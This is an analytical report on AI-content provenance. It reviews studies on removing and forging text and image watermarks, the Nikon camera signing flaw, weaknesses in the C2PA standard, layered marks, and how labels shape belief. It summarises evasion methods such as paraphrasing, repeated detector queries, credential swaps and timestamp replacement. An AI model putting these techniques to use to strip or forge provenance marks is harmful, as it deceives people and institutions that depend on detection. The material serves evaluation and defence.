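One possible reason is that good answers fall into separate groups, with worse answers between them. Harel-Canada and colleagues give the example of turning *Star Wars* into *The Lord of the Rings* by small edits. Partway through, the story would be a muddle of both, and an attacker who rejects every drop in quality could never get past that point.

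The first premise also held up poorly. People compared 795 altered texts with the originals, and the researchers then tested how well software could predict their verdicts. The best judge, a specially trained version of GPT-4o, scored 77.4 out of 100 on a measure that counts both kinds of error. It was too expensive to run at every step, so the attacks used one that scored about 70.

With these tools, the attacks removed the watermark 26.1 percent of the time on average. Human reviewers found that about 60 percent of the successful attacks they examined made the text worse. If an attack counts as successful only when the text is also at least as good as the original, the success rate was 10.5 percent.

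The 10.5 percent average includes some very weak attacks. Replacing single words never worked against one of the three schemes, while rewriting sentence by sentence defeated a different scheme 75 percent of the time, or 49 percent after the quality review. A determined attacker would choose the better method, so the average understates the risk they pose.

These results show that the theorem's premises failed for the tools tested, but they don't refute the theorem itself. Harel-Canada and colleagues acknowledge that better judges could make the attack practical, and models have improved a great deal since GPT-4o was released in 2024. A text can also lose its watermark long before it loses all trace of its origin. An essay could keep its argument and examples while its pattern of green words disappears, so the theorem's random walk is sufficient but not necessary for removing a watermark.

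### The forensic study

A simple paraphrase did far better in a July 2026 study. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (Tamim and Khan, 2026) tested whether a positive result from Kirchenbauer's scheme, Unigram or an open-source implementation of SynthID-Text would be good enough for a court. For each scheme, Tamim and Khan generated 30 marked texts, had a small language model paraphrase them repeatedly, and kept the paraphrases that an automated measure rated as close in meaning, which left 846 valid runs.

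| | Kirchenbauer's scheme | Unigram | SynthID-Text (open-source version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked texts missed before any attack | 21 of 30 (70%) | 25 of 30 (83%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Valid paraphrase runs | 304 | 306 | 236 |
| Runs on texts detected at first | 100 | 41 | 59 |
| Watermark no longer detected | 100 (100%) | 41 (100%) | 58 (98.3%) |
| Human-written controls wrongly flagged | 0 of 237 | 0 of 237 | 10 of 184 (5.4%) |

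The evidence for the removal rates comes from only 20 texts, despite the 846 runs. In 646 runs, the detector had already missed the original text, so there was no detected mark to remove. The other 200 runs are repeated paraphrases of the 20 texts.

Those texts were also only 50 tokens long, well under the 200-token minimum in the EU's Code of Practice, which probably explains many of the misses that occurred before any attack. With green and red lists of equal size, a 50-token passage needs 40 green tokens to reach a z-score of 4. Short texts are also easier to paraphrase past the detector. If a 50-token passage has 42 green tokens, turning 3 of them red is enough. A 500-token passage with the same share of green tokens would have 420, and a paraphrase would have to turn 126 of them red.

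The SynthID-Text detector in the study could return "uncertain" as well as yes or no, and it did so for all 24 of the marked texts it missed. Nearly all the 58 successful attacks also ended in "uncertain", not in a finding that the text was unmarked. Moving the threshold by 10 percent changed 93.6 percent of the verdicts. The false positives, including a standard typing-test sentence, are just as worrying for anyone accused on this evidence. The study did not test Google's own detector, which may behave differently.

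Tamim and Khan scored the schemes against the Daubert factors, which US federal judges use to decide whether to admit scientific evidence. All three schemes passed on testability and peer review, passed only partly on general acceptance, and failed on having a known error rate and recognised standards for their use.

The study also introduced a 60-point scale based on the Daubert factors and on federal guidance for handling digital evidence. Kirchenbauer's scheme scored 37 and SynthID-Text 35, both below the pass mark of 40. Unigram scored 40 and passed conditionally, even though it missed more marked texts than any other scheme and could no longer detect any of those it had first found. Tamim and Khan see this as a warning about scorecards in general, because points for documentation and ease of use can offset a failure to detect anything.

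The unstable error rates are a stronger argument against using watermarks in court than paraphrasing is. Paraphrasing helps a person who does it before anyone else sees the text. Tamim and Khan imagine a defence lawyer who paraphrases the prosecution's exhibit and shows that the watermark has gone, but the original exhibit would still contain its watermark.

### Why the two studies disagree

| | Harel-Canada and colleagues | Tamim and Khan |
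|---|---|---|
| Attack | Many successive edits, each kept only if a software judge approved | One paraphrase |
| Typical text | An essay, story or article, such as a 500-word news report | 50 tokens |
| What counts as removal | The score returns to the normal range for unmarked text | The detector no longer reports a watermark |
| Check on quality | Software, then human reviewers | Automated comparison of meaning |
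| Removal rate | 26.1%, or 10.5% after human review | 98.3% to 100% of texts detected at first |

The definition of removal alone can greatly change the measured success rate, as the paraphrases in *Vaporizer* show. Ng and colleagues counted a watermark as removed only if the z-score fell below 0, and by that standard their best paraphrase succeeded 23 percent of the time. This test is very demanding, since roughly a third of unmarked texts would fail it. Harel-Canada and colleagues would have set the threshold at about 2.3 for the same scheme, and nearly 90 percent of the paraphrases would probably have succeeded. Tamim and Khan used a threshold of 4. The highest score after the paraphrase was 3.5, so all of the paraphrases would have succeeded by their standard.

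The right standard for removal depends on what the person removing the mark wants. A student who wants to avoid an accusation only needs her text to score below her university's detection threshold. Someone who fears a more sensitive detector in the future would want the text to look like ordinary unmarked writing.

Longer tests suggest that paraphrasing is a serious weakness, even if 100 percent is too high. Tamim and Khan cite Liang and colleagues' comparison of ten schemes on three language models. SynthID-Text's detection rate fell from 99.8 percent to 49.8 percent after moderate paraphrasing and to 23.2 percent after translation. After one paraphrase by ChatGPT, no scheme's watermark was detected more than 30 percent of the time. The low success rate in *Sandcastles* therefore applies more to attacks made of many small, supervised edits than to a cheat who asks another chatbot to rewrite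 the whole text.

### Attacks on image watermarks

Even if an image watermark survives compression and cropping, it may not survive software trained to remove it. *Disentangle and Drop* (2026) describes a remover that learned to separate a picture's content from its watermark. It worked against seven families of watermark without being adjusted for each one. Adding stronger noise instead removed marks mainly by damaging the picture.

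UnMarker, the best-known attack that requires no knowledge of the watermarking scheme, also needs no access to the detector. According to the University of Waterloo's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes*, it worked more than half the time on different AI models, including ones protected by SynthID and Stable Signature. The United Nations University reports that it cut SynthID's detection rate from 100 percent to about 21 percent, and that the highest detection rate after the attack for any system tested was 43 percent. A detector that found 43 percent of attacked images would still be useful if it almost never flagged unmarked ones. In that case, the university's article is wrong that any rate below 50 percent is essentially worthless because chance would do as well.

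Accounts differ on how much UnMarker degrades image quality. The university describes the changes as invisible to the naked eye. *DeMark* (2026), which presents a competing attack, reports that UnMarker causes noticeable quality loss and takes up to five minutes of computing per image.

General-purpose image models may make watermarks easier to remove for people without specialist skills. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) compared them with UnMarker on images watermarked with Tree-Ring. One widely available model removed the watermark more effectively than UnMarker when neither attack involved cropping. With cropping, UnMarker did better, leaving 18 percent of the watermarks detectable, compared with 56 percent for the general-purpose model.

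Removal rates were higher in a competition at NeurIPS 2024, a large machine-learning conference. Teams received 300 watermarked images in each of two tracks and had to defeat the detector while preserving image quality. *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning entry, which removed 95.7 percent of the watermarks when the team didn't know which schemes the organisers had used, and 96.3 percent when it did. The detectors were set to flag one unmarked image in a thousand.

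The winners also had the best quality scores in both tracks. An early version of their method for the known schemes removed 97.7 percent of the watermarks but left the pictures visibly duller. Restoring the colours and contrast made some of the watermarks detectable again. The runner-up in the track with unknown schemes removed 93.7 percent, so the result didn't depend on one exceptional team.

Newer watermarks can do better against existing attacks. *SERUM* (2026) describes a watermark whose detector still found it more than 99 percent of the time after four kinds of attack, about 90 percent after two harsher ones and 58 percent after the most destructive. The detector had not been trained on these attacks, but the attackers had not adapted to SERUM, and the test allowed ten times as many false positives as the NeurIPS competition did.

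All these tests used pictures or, in some cases, video, so they are only a rough guide to how well a mark in a voice recording would resist removal.

### Was SynthID broken in 2026?

In April 2026 a software developer claimed he had reverse-engineered SynthID and could strip its watermark from images. Google denied it. Weatherbed (2026), in *Has Google's AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?*, judged the claim "Kind of, but not really." The developer admitted he had confused the decoder without deleting the watermark.

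This is evasion rather than removal, because the watermark is still in the picture but the detector no longer detects it. A check today gives the same negative result in either case, but an improved detector might later find the evaded watermark, which would be impossible if it had been removed.

An academic attack four months later was more successful. In *MarkNull*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) assumed an attacker who knew nothing about the watermark and couldn't use the detector. On nine research schemes, the attack left an average of 53 percent of the hidden bits correct, where guessing would give 50. With a 48-bit signature like Stable Signature's, this would mean about 25 correct bits, well below the 41 needed for a confident match. For these schemes, the attack came close to true removal. A faster version took half a second per image, and the loss of quality was hard to see.

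There is less evidence on SynthID. Cao and colleagues tested 20 images, using the Gemini app as the detector, and all 20 escaped detection. That result is compatible with a true success rate as low as 86 percent. Gemini's replies are also hard to interpret because they can include the model's own judgment of the image. When The Intercept used Gemini to check the doctored White House photograph, the reporters also submitted a cropped and re-encoded copy and an undoctored version. Controls like these make Gemini's replies easier to interpret, but they don't measure how much of the watermark signal remains. The test by Cao and colleagues therefore shows that SynthID detection can be evaded without visible damage to the image, but it doesn't show that the watermark was erased.

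Cao and colleagues also built software to recognise pictures that had been through their attack. If such tools prove reliable, they could detect that a watermark has been removed.

### When the attacker can check the result

None of these attacks on SynthID required its detector, but access to one would help. An attacker whose method works half the time could keep trying until the detector no longer finds the watermark, instead of publishing a picture without knowing whether the attack worked. If the attempts were independent, five would be enough 97 percent of the time. In practice the gain would be smaller, because the watermark is harder to remove from some pictures than from others.

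The published results fit this pattern. In *Sandcastles*, an attacker who could watch the detector's score and stop at the lowest point would have succeeded 36.4 percent of the time instead of 26.1 percent. The teams at NeurIPS could submit images for scoring up to five times a day, so even teams that didn't know the schemes got some feedback.

Google fully released its SynthID detector to the public on October 7, 2026 (Romero, 2026, *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*). A forger who tries to remove the watermark from a picture can therefore check whether it worked before posting the picture. Anthropic restricts access to its text detector, which makes this kind of testing harder.

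### Whom do the marks stop?

| Who | Signed metadata | Text watermark | Image watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A careless user who shares the output as it came | Caught if the platform reads or keeps the metadata | Usually caught if the passage is long enough | Usually caught |
| A casual cheat who makes a small effort | Not caught after a screenshot | Often caught after light edits, seldom after a full paraphrase | Usually caught after cropping or filters, less often after an AI model redraws the picture |
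| A determined deceiver | Not caught | Not caught | Seldom caught, though removal may take time and skill |

Experts disagree about whether this is good enough. Tom Goldstein, who co-invented the green-list scheme, regards watermarking as harm reduction. "It's OK to have a system that can only detect some things," he says in TRAILS's *Researchers Tested AI Watermarks—and Broke All of Them*. Soheil Feizi, who led the tests in that article, doubts that watermarks are a good use of companies' resources and suggests people may have to get used to having no reliable way to flag AI images.

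Goldstein's view is more convincing where most people have little reason to hide anything. A platform that wants to label ordinary AI pictures can tolerate a few determined evaders. A university has a harder problem, because its watermark detector would catch students who paste in a chatbot's answer but miss those who have a second chatbot rewrite it. Election officials who fear a professional disinformation campaign would gain least, because its operators can remove the mark or use a model that never adds one.

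## Can marks be forged, and does combining methods help?

A forged mark is worse than a lost one. A careful user who finds no mark on a picture will look for other evidence, but a forged mark gives the user a reason not to. Forgers can use marks to pass off a fake picture as real or a real one as fake. People who have seen a forged credential pass every check also have less reason to trust genuine ones.

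### The camera that signed a picture it never took

On August 27, 2025, Nikon released firmware that let its Z6 III camera attach Content Credentials to photographs, a feature it presented as protection for people and businesses against falsified images. Eight days later, the company confirmed a flaw. Photographer Adam Horshack had made the camera sign a picture from another camera that had no credentials. He then made it sign an AI-generated image of a pug flying an airliner, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025).

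The flaw was in one of the camera's ordinary shooting modes. heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* notes that Horshack did not have to crack any cryptography. The signature on the pug image was genuine and the hash matched. The only false part was the camera's record that it had taken the picture, and no signature or hash check can detect that.

Nikon suspended the service and later in September emailed everyone who had registered for it. In the email, reproduced in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates*, Nikon wrote that it would invalidate all the certificates it had loaded onto cameras, and that the credentials on users' pictures were "no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance". Honest photographers lost their credentials too, because revocation applies to a whole certificate, not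 to single pictures. The service was still disabled in August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026).

These measures did not stop forged pictures from passing verification. A camera that already had a certificate could keep signing pictures as long as its owner didn't connect it to Nikon's cloud service. Verification tools could reject those pictures only by checking whether Nikon had revoked the certificate, and PetaPixel reported that the available tools did not do this by default. When Horshack forced them to check, they correctly rejected his forged pictures.

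### Why a key in a camera is weaker than one in a data centre

An AI company that signs pictures in its own data centre controls the machines, and its administrators have every reason to prevent misuse of the signing service. But a camera or laptop that signs pictures may belong to the forger. Young and colleagues explain that the owner of a PC can usually replace or alter any program on it, including the one that writes manifests. A security chip can stop the owner from copying the signing key, but it does much less to stop an unauthorised program from using the key on the device.

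Horshack never needed to extract Nikon's key, so protecting the key better would not have helped. A camera also has to protect everything between the lens and the signature. According to Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*, its technology can verify that the camera photographed a three-dimensional subject and not a flat image on a screen. This makes it harder to pass off a fake image as authentic by photographing it, though as of December 2026 the service covers only still pictures.

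Phones are easier to secure than PCs. Android and iOS can detect whether the owner has disabled the system's protections, and they can prove to an outside service that the expected signing software is running unmodified. Securing PCs would require redesigning many of their programs.

Moving all signing to data centres would exclude some of the people who need it most. Someone who films police violence during an internet shutdown can only sign on the device. Young and colleagues therefore want platforms to show credentials from offline devices, but to discourage viewers from trusting them too much when the certificate records a low security level. In January 2026 C2PA had no guidance on this, and Young and colleagues expected confusion if each platform chose its own method.

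### Is the standard itself at fault?

In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) argue that the trouble goes well beyond one camera. The team, mainly from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, included a researcher from the US National Security Agency. They carried out the first formal-methods analysis of C2PA's core protocols, describing them mathematically and working out what an attacker could do without breaking the rules. They also tested real checkers and reviewed an early version of the conformance program.

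The researchers judged the C2PA standard against five goals. C2PA claims the first two in the table, and the researchers added the other three, which they consider essential for any such system.

| Goal | Why it fails |
|---|---|
| Checkers detect tampering with the credential | Checkers need not look for revoked certificates, so a key that is known to be stolen still works |
| Checkers detect changes to the protected parts of the file | The same |
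| The signer and the checker agree on the time of signing | An attacker can replace the time-stamp without detection |
| Checkers with the same version and trust lists agree with each other | The rules leave too much open, and certification doesn't test for it |
| Checkers detect changes anywhere in the file | Signers may exclude parts of it |

The first two failures are limited to attackers who can use a signing key. Someone without one still can't change a signed statement undetected. Golaszewski and colleagues regard the underlying cryptography as well tested and blame the way C2PA puts it together. But keys do get stolen or misused, and revocation is then the main remedy.

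C2PA left the revocation check optional because querying the issuer can expose what a user is viewing. Golaszewski and colleagues reply that C2PA forbids a more private method, in which the issuer publishes a list of all revoked certificates. A checker that downloads the whole list can look up any certificate without revealing which one. This seems a strong answer, since it removes the reason for leaving the check optional.

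The time-stamp fails because it protects the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the time-stamp. Someone could take the flooded-street picture from March, remove its time-stamp and attach a new one from June. An honest time-stamping service issues only the current time, so the swap would normally make a picture look newer than it is, which could help someone present an old disaster as today's news. The researchers propose recording trusted time evidence in a signed assertion, which an attacker could not swap in this way.

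Horshack's pug shows how checkers disagree. Months after Nikon revoked the certificate, Adobe's checker still reported the signature as valid, while another conforming checker, Verifieddit, called it invalid. Neither mentioned the revocation. (Golaszewski and colleagues date the revocation to November 2025, although Nikon announced it in September.)

Google's Pixel 10 Pro had a different problem. It excluded a photograph's location from the protected part of the file, which the standard allows so that people can delete such details later. The researchers changed the location, and a conforming checker displayed the false one without detecting the change. Someone could use this method to make a genuine picture of a protest appear to come from another city.

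They also criticise the conformance program for relying largely on what applicants report about their own products, without examining source code. This weakens the "Trusted" result, because users have no independent evidence that a certified checker works as the standard requires.

According to Golaszewski and colleagues, version 2.3 of the C2PA standard and the Pixel 10 Pro include some of the changes they suggested. Version 2.4, released in April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns.

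They advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. The advice is hard to dispute for records that must last, because a picture from a pilot by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months. A newsroom is in a better position if it checks for revocation itself and treats the credential as one piece of evidence among several.

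### Making a real picture look fake

Someone who wants to discredit a real photograph may not need to forge a mark. Suppose someone had opened the genuine photograph of McConnell in an AI editor and erased a speck on the wall. The editor would have accurately signed a statement that AI had modified the picture. If a platform reduced that statement to the label "made or edited with AI", the person could have shared the labelled copy as proof that McConnell's office had faked the photograph.

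Young and colleagues call this a reversal attack, and their main defence is to record more detail about the edit. A manifest can record which part of a picture was edited and include a small copy of the original. A user who saw both would realise that AI had changed only a patch of wall. A tool that reads only the watermark can't show this.

The attacker can also give the real photograph to an image generator, ask for a close imitation and post that. Detectors will correctly report the imitation as AI-generated, and people who can't tell the two pictures apart may reject the original as well. Young and colleagues consider a digital signature on the original the only trustworthy protection against claims that it is AI-generated. The signature helps only if people can find the original. They suggest that if photographers could one day store their manifests in a distributed system, people might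 be able to recover the original record.

Marks without signatures are easier to abuse. Anyone can paste the Content Credentials icon onto a picture, or change the date in a photo's Exif data so that last year's flood seems to have happened today. California's rule that large platforms must show provenance data in widely adopted formats could make this worse, because Exif and IPTC metadata are widely adopted. Young and colleagues warn that platforms may display manipulated entries from them.

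### Forged watermarks

A forged text watermark could make a company's model appear to have written something it didn't, such as instructions for a crime. Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev (2024), in *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark*, measured how often an attacker without the secret key could forge the watermark. They counted an attempt as successful only if the text was high quality and was identified as watermarked by a detector set to wrongly flag one unmarked text in a thousand. The forged texts averaged about 450 tokens.

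| Watermark under attack | Successful forgeries |
|---|---|
| Earlier green-list schemes | More than 80% |
| SynthID-Text | 4% |
| SynthID-Text, with three times as many queries to the model | 15% |
| The same, against a detector also trained on the model's own output | 5% |

SynthID-Text did much better than the older schemes, but these results are only a rough guide to the risk today. The researchers used a small open model instead of Gemini, and they had not adapted their attack to SynthID-Text. A low success rate is also less reassuring than it looks, because a forger needs only one success, and at 4 percent a hundred attempts would produce about four. The forger would need a detector to identify them, which is another reason for companies to be careful about who can query one.

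Forged texts also left statistical traces that a second test could often find, given enough text. A provider accused of producing a harmful document might therefore be able to show that the watermark was forged.

Making a watermark harder to forge can also make it easier to remove. SynthID-Text bases its scores on the previous four tokens, which makes the pattern harder to learn but easier to disrupt. In the same experiments, ordinary paraphrasing removed the watermark more than 90 percent of the time. This trade-off is reasonable where a false accusation would do more harm than a failure to detect AI text.

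Young and colleagues describe copying a watermark from one image to another as difficult but not impossible, especially with machine learning. The detector would then find a valid identifier that belongs to a different image. A user who saw only "watermark found" would be deceived, but one who could look up the original would notice that the images didn't match.

### Recovering a lost credential

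That lookup is the basis of layering, which links several marks so that one can make up for the loss of another. When Fabrikam's generator makes the picture of the flooded street, it can add a watermark containing an identifier, sign the manifest, and save a copy of the manifest online under the same identifier. Recovery then takes four steps:

1. A platform strips the manifest from the file.
2. A checker finds no manifest but reads the identifier in the watermark.
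3. It uses the identifier to retrieve the stored manifest.
4. It hashes the picture and compares the result with the hash in that manifest.

A watermark can link a file to its Content Credentials. C2PA calls this link a soft binding because it can survive changes that break a hash. A fingerprint can provide the same link, although two different pictures sometimes have the same fingerprint.

How much the user learns depends on whether the hashes match. If the platform removed only the manifest, they match and the user has the full record back. But platforms usually recompress pictures as well, so the hashes differ. The user then has good evidence that the copy came from an AI-made original, but doesn't know what has changed since. To find out, someone would have to compare the copy with the small preview in the record, if there is one.

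Young and colleagues worked through what a checker might find when a file has all three kinds of protection. The manifest can be valid, mismatched or missing. The watermark and the fingerprint can each give five results, such as a match, no match or a failed connection to the database. The study lists 60 combinations and rates 20 of them as high confidence:

| What the checker finds | Combinations | Confidence |
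|---|---|---|
| The attached manifest is valid and its hash matches | 16 | High |
| The watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches | 4 | High |
| Anything else | 40 | Low, lowest or none |

These figures count possible outcomes, not pictures. Young and colleagues expect that, until Content Credentials are more common, most files will fall into the worst category, where there is nothing to validate.

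Two of the four combinations in the second row show that layering can expose a forgery. In both, the file carries a manifest that doesn't match the picture, but the watermark leads to a stored manifest that does. Someone has probably swapped the credential, and the checker can recover the original. Fingerprints alone never produce a high-confidence result, because a person has to confirm that the pictures match.

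"High confidence" here applies only to whether the file is the one that somebody signed and whether the signed statements are unchanged. Young and colleagues add that they can also affirm the statements' accuracy when Microsoft is the signer and both generation and signing took place online, though accepting this means trusting Microsoft's account of its own systems.

Microsoft's study recommends that public tools consider showing only high-confidence results and leave weaker signals to forensic investigators, since people may put too much trust in a doubtful match. Followed strictly, this would hide a lot of useful evidence. OpenAI's checker helped expose the fake picture of McConnell on life support by finding a watermark. If X had recompressed the picture, that result would have fallen below Microsoft's threshold. The study also allows tools to show weaker results if the tools clearly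 separate them from high-confidence ones, which seems the better choice for a watermark that has survived on a reposted picture.

### When two valid marks disagree

Microsoft's procedure has a weakness at the first step. If the attached manifest is valid and its hash matches, the checker accepts the file without needing to read the watermark. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) shows what this can miss.

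Researchers generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL, an open model, and added Meta's Pixel Seal watermark. They signed one set of copies with a manifest stating that AI had made the picture. For another set, the manifest recorded only an edit in a photo program and omitted the AI-origin field, as the standard permits. Every file in the second set passed the signature check as a human edit, while its watermark identified it as AI-generated.

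Content Credentials Verify, a public checker, described the same picture as AI-generated with the first manifest and as human-edited with the second. It warned that it didn't recognise the certificate's issuer, because the researchers had made their own certificate. To avoid that warning, a forger would need either a certificate from a trusted issuer or an approved editing program that didn't record the picture's AI origin.

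Nemecek and colleagues then compared the two marks, using software that flagged any file with an AI watermark and a valid manifest that didn't mention AI. It sorted all 3,500 test files correctly, including 1,500 that the team had compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot before signing. The results were well clear of the detector's threshold, which required 75 percent of the watermark's bits to be correct. Unmarked pictures averaged 50 percent, and the worst altered copy had 90 percent.

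The perfect score shows that the comparison is easy to make. It doesn't show that the comparison would catch a determined forger, because the researchers controlled both the signing and the detection, used one unusually robust watermark and did not try to remove it. A forger who removed the watermark first would have a file with a valid manifest and no watermark, as an authentic photograph would. Nemecek and colleagues consider that failure arguably more dangerous than a contradiction, because even a joint check can't detect it.

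A contradiction between marks also doesn't prove that anyone lied. A designer might download an AI picture that has already lost its credential and brighten it in a program that writes a new one. The new credential would correctly record the brightening but not the picture's origin. A checker should therefore report that the marks conflict and let the user investigate, instead of declaring the picture fake.

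Nemecek and colleagues suggest that C2PA could require signing software to check for existing watermarks before it issues a manifest. This would prevent many accidental contradictions between the two marks, but the software would need access to each company's detector. In March 2026, the researchers knew of no deployed tool that compared a manifest with a watermark. Microsoft's list of combinations, which Young and colleagues describe as incomplete, does not include a valid manifest with a watermark that leads to a different record. Files with this conflict may become more common now that the EU's Code of Practice calls for both marks on images.

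### What a second layer repairs

| Problem | Does layering help? |
|---|---|
| A platform strips the credential | Yes, if the watermark survives and the manifest store is still available |
| Someone swaps the credential for one that doesn't match the picture | Yes, the watermark can lead back to the original |
| Someone copies a watermark from another picture | Yes, if the user or the checker compares the picture with the stored record |
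| A signer leaves out the AI origin | Only if the generator's watermark survives and the checker compares the marks |
| A thief signs a fake with a stolen key | Only in the same case, or if the checker looks for revoked certificates |
| A generator adds no marks | No |

Combining methods helps most against accidental loss, because a platform that strips metadata isn't also trying to remove the watermark. A forger can attack each method in turn. Horshack made his pug image with Gemini, so it may have started with a SynthID watermark that contradicted the camera's signature. He then enlarged it with AI and reduced it to two tones, and the watermark may not have survived.

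Until someone notices that a signing key has been stolen, the issuer will not have revoked its certificate, so even a checker that looks for revocations will accept a forgery signed with that key. If the forgery came from a generator that adds no watermark, a watermark check will not expose it either. Young and colleagues expect the most capable attackers, such as governments and organised crime, to be able to defeat all three methods even when companies implement them well.

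## What can a user conclude from a mark, or from the lack of one?

Finding a mark on a picture makes it more likely that AI produced the picture, and finding none makes it less likely. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the size of each change. It needs three numbers:

- p, the share of pictures like this one that are AI-made
- s, the share of AI-made pictures in which the user would find a mark
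- f, the share of other pictures in which the user would find one by mistake

The value of s depends on three factors. Coverage is the share of AI-made pictures that their generators mark, survival is the share of those marks still present when the picture reaches the user, and detection is the share of surviving marks that the user's software finds. Multiplying the three gives s. The rule is then:

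P(AI, given a mark) = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

P(AI, given no mark) = p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

Take an invented feed in which 30 percent of the pictures are AI-made. Coverage is 0.6, survival 0.5 and detection 0.9, so s is 0.27. The detector wrongly reports a mark in 1 of every 1,000 other pictures. For 10,000 pictures, the results are:

| | Mark found | No mark found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
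| AI-made | 810 | 2,190 | 3,000 |
| Not AI-made | 7 | 6,993 | 7,000 |

Of the 817 pictures with a mark, 810 (about 99 percent) are AI-made. Of the 9,183 without one, 2,190 (about 24 percent) are AI-made. A user who initially put the chance that a picture was AI-made at 30 percent should therefore be nearly certain after finding a mark, but should hardly change their estimate after finding none.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a C2PA manifest as evidence of provenance when present and "silent when absent". That is nearly true at these rates, but the absence of a mark would mean much more if marking improved:

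| Coverage, survival, detection | s | Probability of AI origin if no mark is found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.27 | 24% |
| 1, 0.5, 1 | 0.50 | 18% |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.86 | 6% |
| 0 for coverage, because the maker avoids tools that add marks | 0 | 30% |

The second row shows that perfect generators and detectors achieve little if platforms destroy half the marks. The last row matters most to anyone checking a suspicious picture. Average coverage describes ordinary pictures, but people mostly check pictures that may be meant to deceive them, and a deceiver can choose a generator that adds no marks. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) cites an audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues that fits this pattern. Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube labelled 61 percent of test uploads that carried standard marks, but only 33 percent of the deepfakes that experts identified in the kinds of risky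 contexts these platforms are supposed to monitor.

The starting probability matters just as much when a mark is found. Suppose a photo agency's archive contains one AI picture in every 1,000. Among 10,000 pictures, the same detector would find marks in about 3 of the 10 AI pictures and, by mistake, in about 10 of the rest. A mark would then mean only a 21 percent chance of AI origin. A false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 is therefore not a 1-in-1,000 chance that a flagged picture is innocent. (It also covers only accidents, not marks that someone has forged.)

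### "Processed by" is weaker than "written by"

Anthropic describes a Claude mark as a sign that Claude may have generated or processed the content, so even a correct detection doesn't prove that Claude was the original author. People also use Claude to proofread, translate, summarise and convert files, and someone may have changed the content afterwards or combined it with other material.

*Watermarks are not the solution* (Earp and three colleagues, 2026) argues that the presence of AI-influenced text may be a poor guide to how much a person contributed intellectually. For example, a researcher might spend a year on a study, write it up in Korean and have Claude translate the paper. The translation can carry a full watermark. Another researcher might ask Claude for an idea, an argument and an outline, then write the paper in her own words, and it would carry no watermark. Even a perfect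 detector would flag only the first paper.

Proofreading falls between these cases. A positive result doesn't show how much of the wording the model changed, or who supplied the facts.

Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels*, give the example of a newsroom that uses AI to transcribe interviews, summarise background documents and suggest headlines, while its editors choose, rewrite and check everything. Readers couldn't tell from a single label on the article which part of the work it referred to. They accept that watermarks suit spam and bot networks, where no person shapes each item, but object to treating the model's involvement as authorship. Germani and Spitale have some personal interest in the question, since they drafted and revised their own paper with AI.

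Such disputes have already begun. *A Berkeley professor wrote about students cutting corners* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a classifier flagged a newspaper article by a Berkeley mathematics professor as partly AI-assisted, although she says she used AI only to edit it. A watermark detector could cause the same dispute even if its result were correct. *Claude AI watermarking is not definitive evidence, say SA experts* (Malinga, 2026) reports that when Anthropic announced its text watermark, South African AI experts warned that it could lead to false claims about authorship.

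### What labels do to belief

Most people never run a detector, so they draw conclusions from whether a platform shows a label. They can't rely on their eyes instead, since a meta-analysis that LeeYouk cites found that people identify deepfakes no better than chance.

*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that separates a picture's origin from the truth of the claim posted with it. In the experiment, 1,354 people in the US and the EU were shown 24 social media posts and asked whether each post's claim was true. Half of the pictures were AI-made, and half of the claims with each kind of picture were true. One group saw no labels. Another saw "AI-Generated" on every AI picture. In a third group, the labels were wrong on a third of the posts.

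In this design, a correct label carried no information about whether a claim was true, but participants used it as if it did:

- They correctly rejected false claims with AI pictures 84.9 percent of the time if the picture had a label and 82.1 percent if it didn't.
- With labels in use, they were less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI pictures.
- They were also more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made pictures.

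Höltervennhoff and colleagues don't state the last two effects in percentage points, but their published model implies that correct answers fell by roughly 5 and 3 points. The side effects were therefore at least as large as the benefit. Overall, people who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, though the difference was barely statistically significant. Even so, 76 percent of them wanted labels on real platforms.

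Participants may have brought this habit from real life. The researchers collected posts from fact-checking sites and couldn't find enough true claims with AI pictures, so they rewrote captions to create some. Someone who mostly sees realistic AI pictures in hoaxes has reason to be suspicious of them. The habit is harmful when a charity illustrates an accurate appeal with a labelled AI picture, or when a hoaxer puts a false caption on a real photograph.

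Other experiments had mixed results on how common the confusion is. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people in total, in which labels lowered belief in political news posts even when the claims were true. In *It Works When It Works*, which also used political images, labels changed people's beliefs about a picture's origin but not about whether it was true. Höltervennhoff and colleagues had asked participants to identify false claims, which may have encouraged them to treat labels as clues. That wouldn't explain the results of the larger study, so the confusion is probably real but depends on the setting.

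Labels on text seem to change readers' judgments of accuracy more than their opinions. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested a representative sample of UK adults and found that a label made an article seem less accurate but didn't reduce support for the policy it discussed. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies. The messages moved their views by almost 10 percentage points on average, and telling readers that AI had written the messages made no significant difference to this effect. A label may therefore satisfy a duty of disclosure without protecting readers from propaganda.

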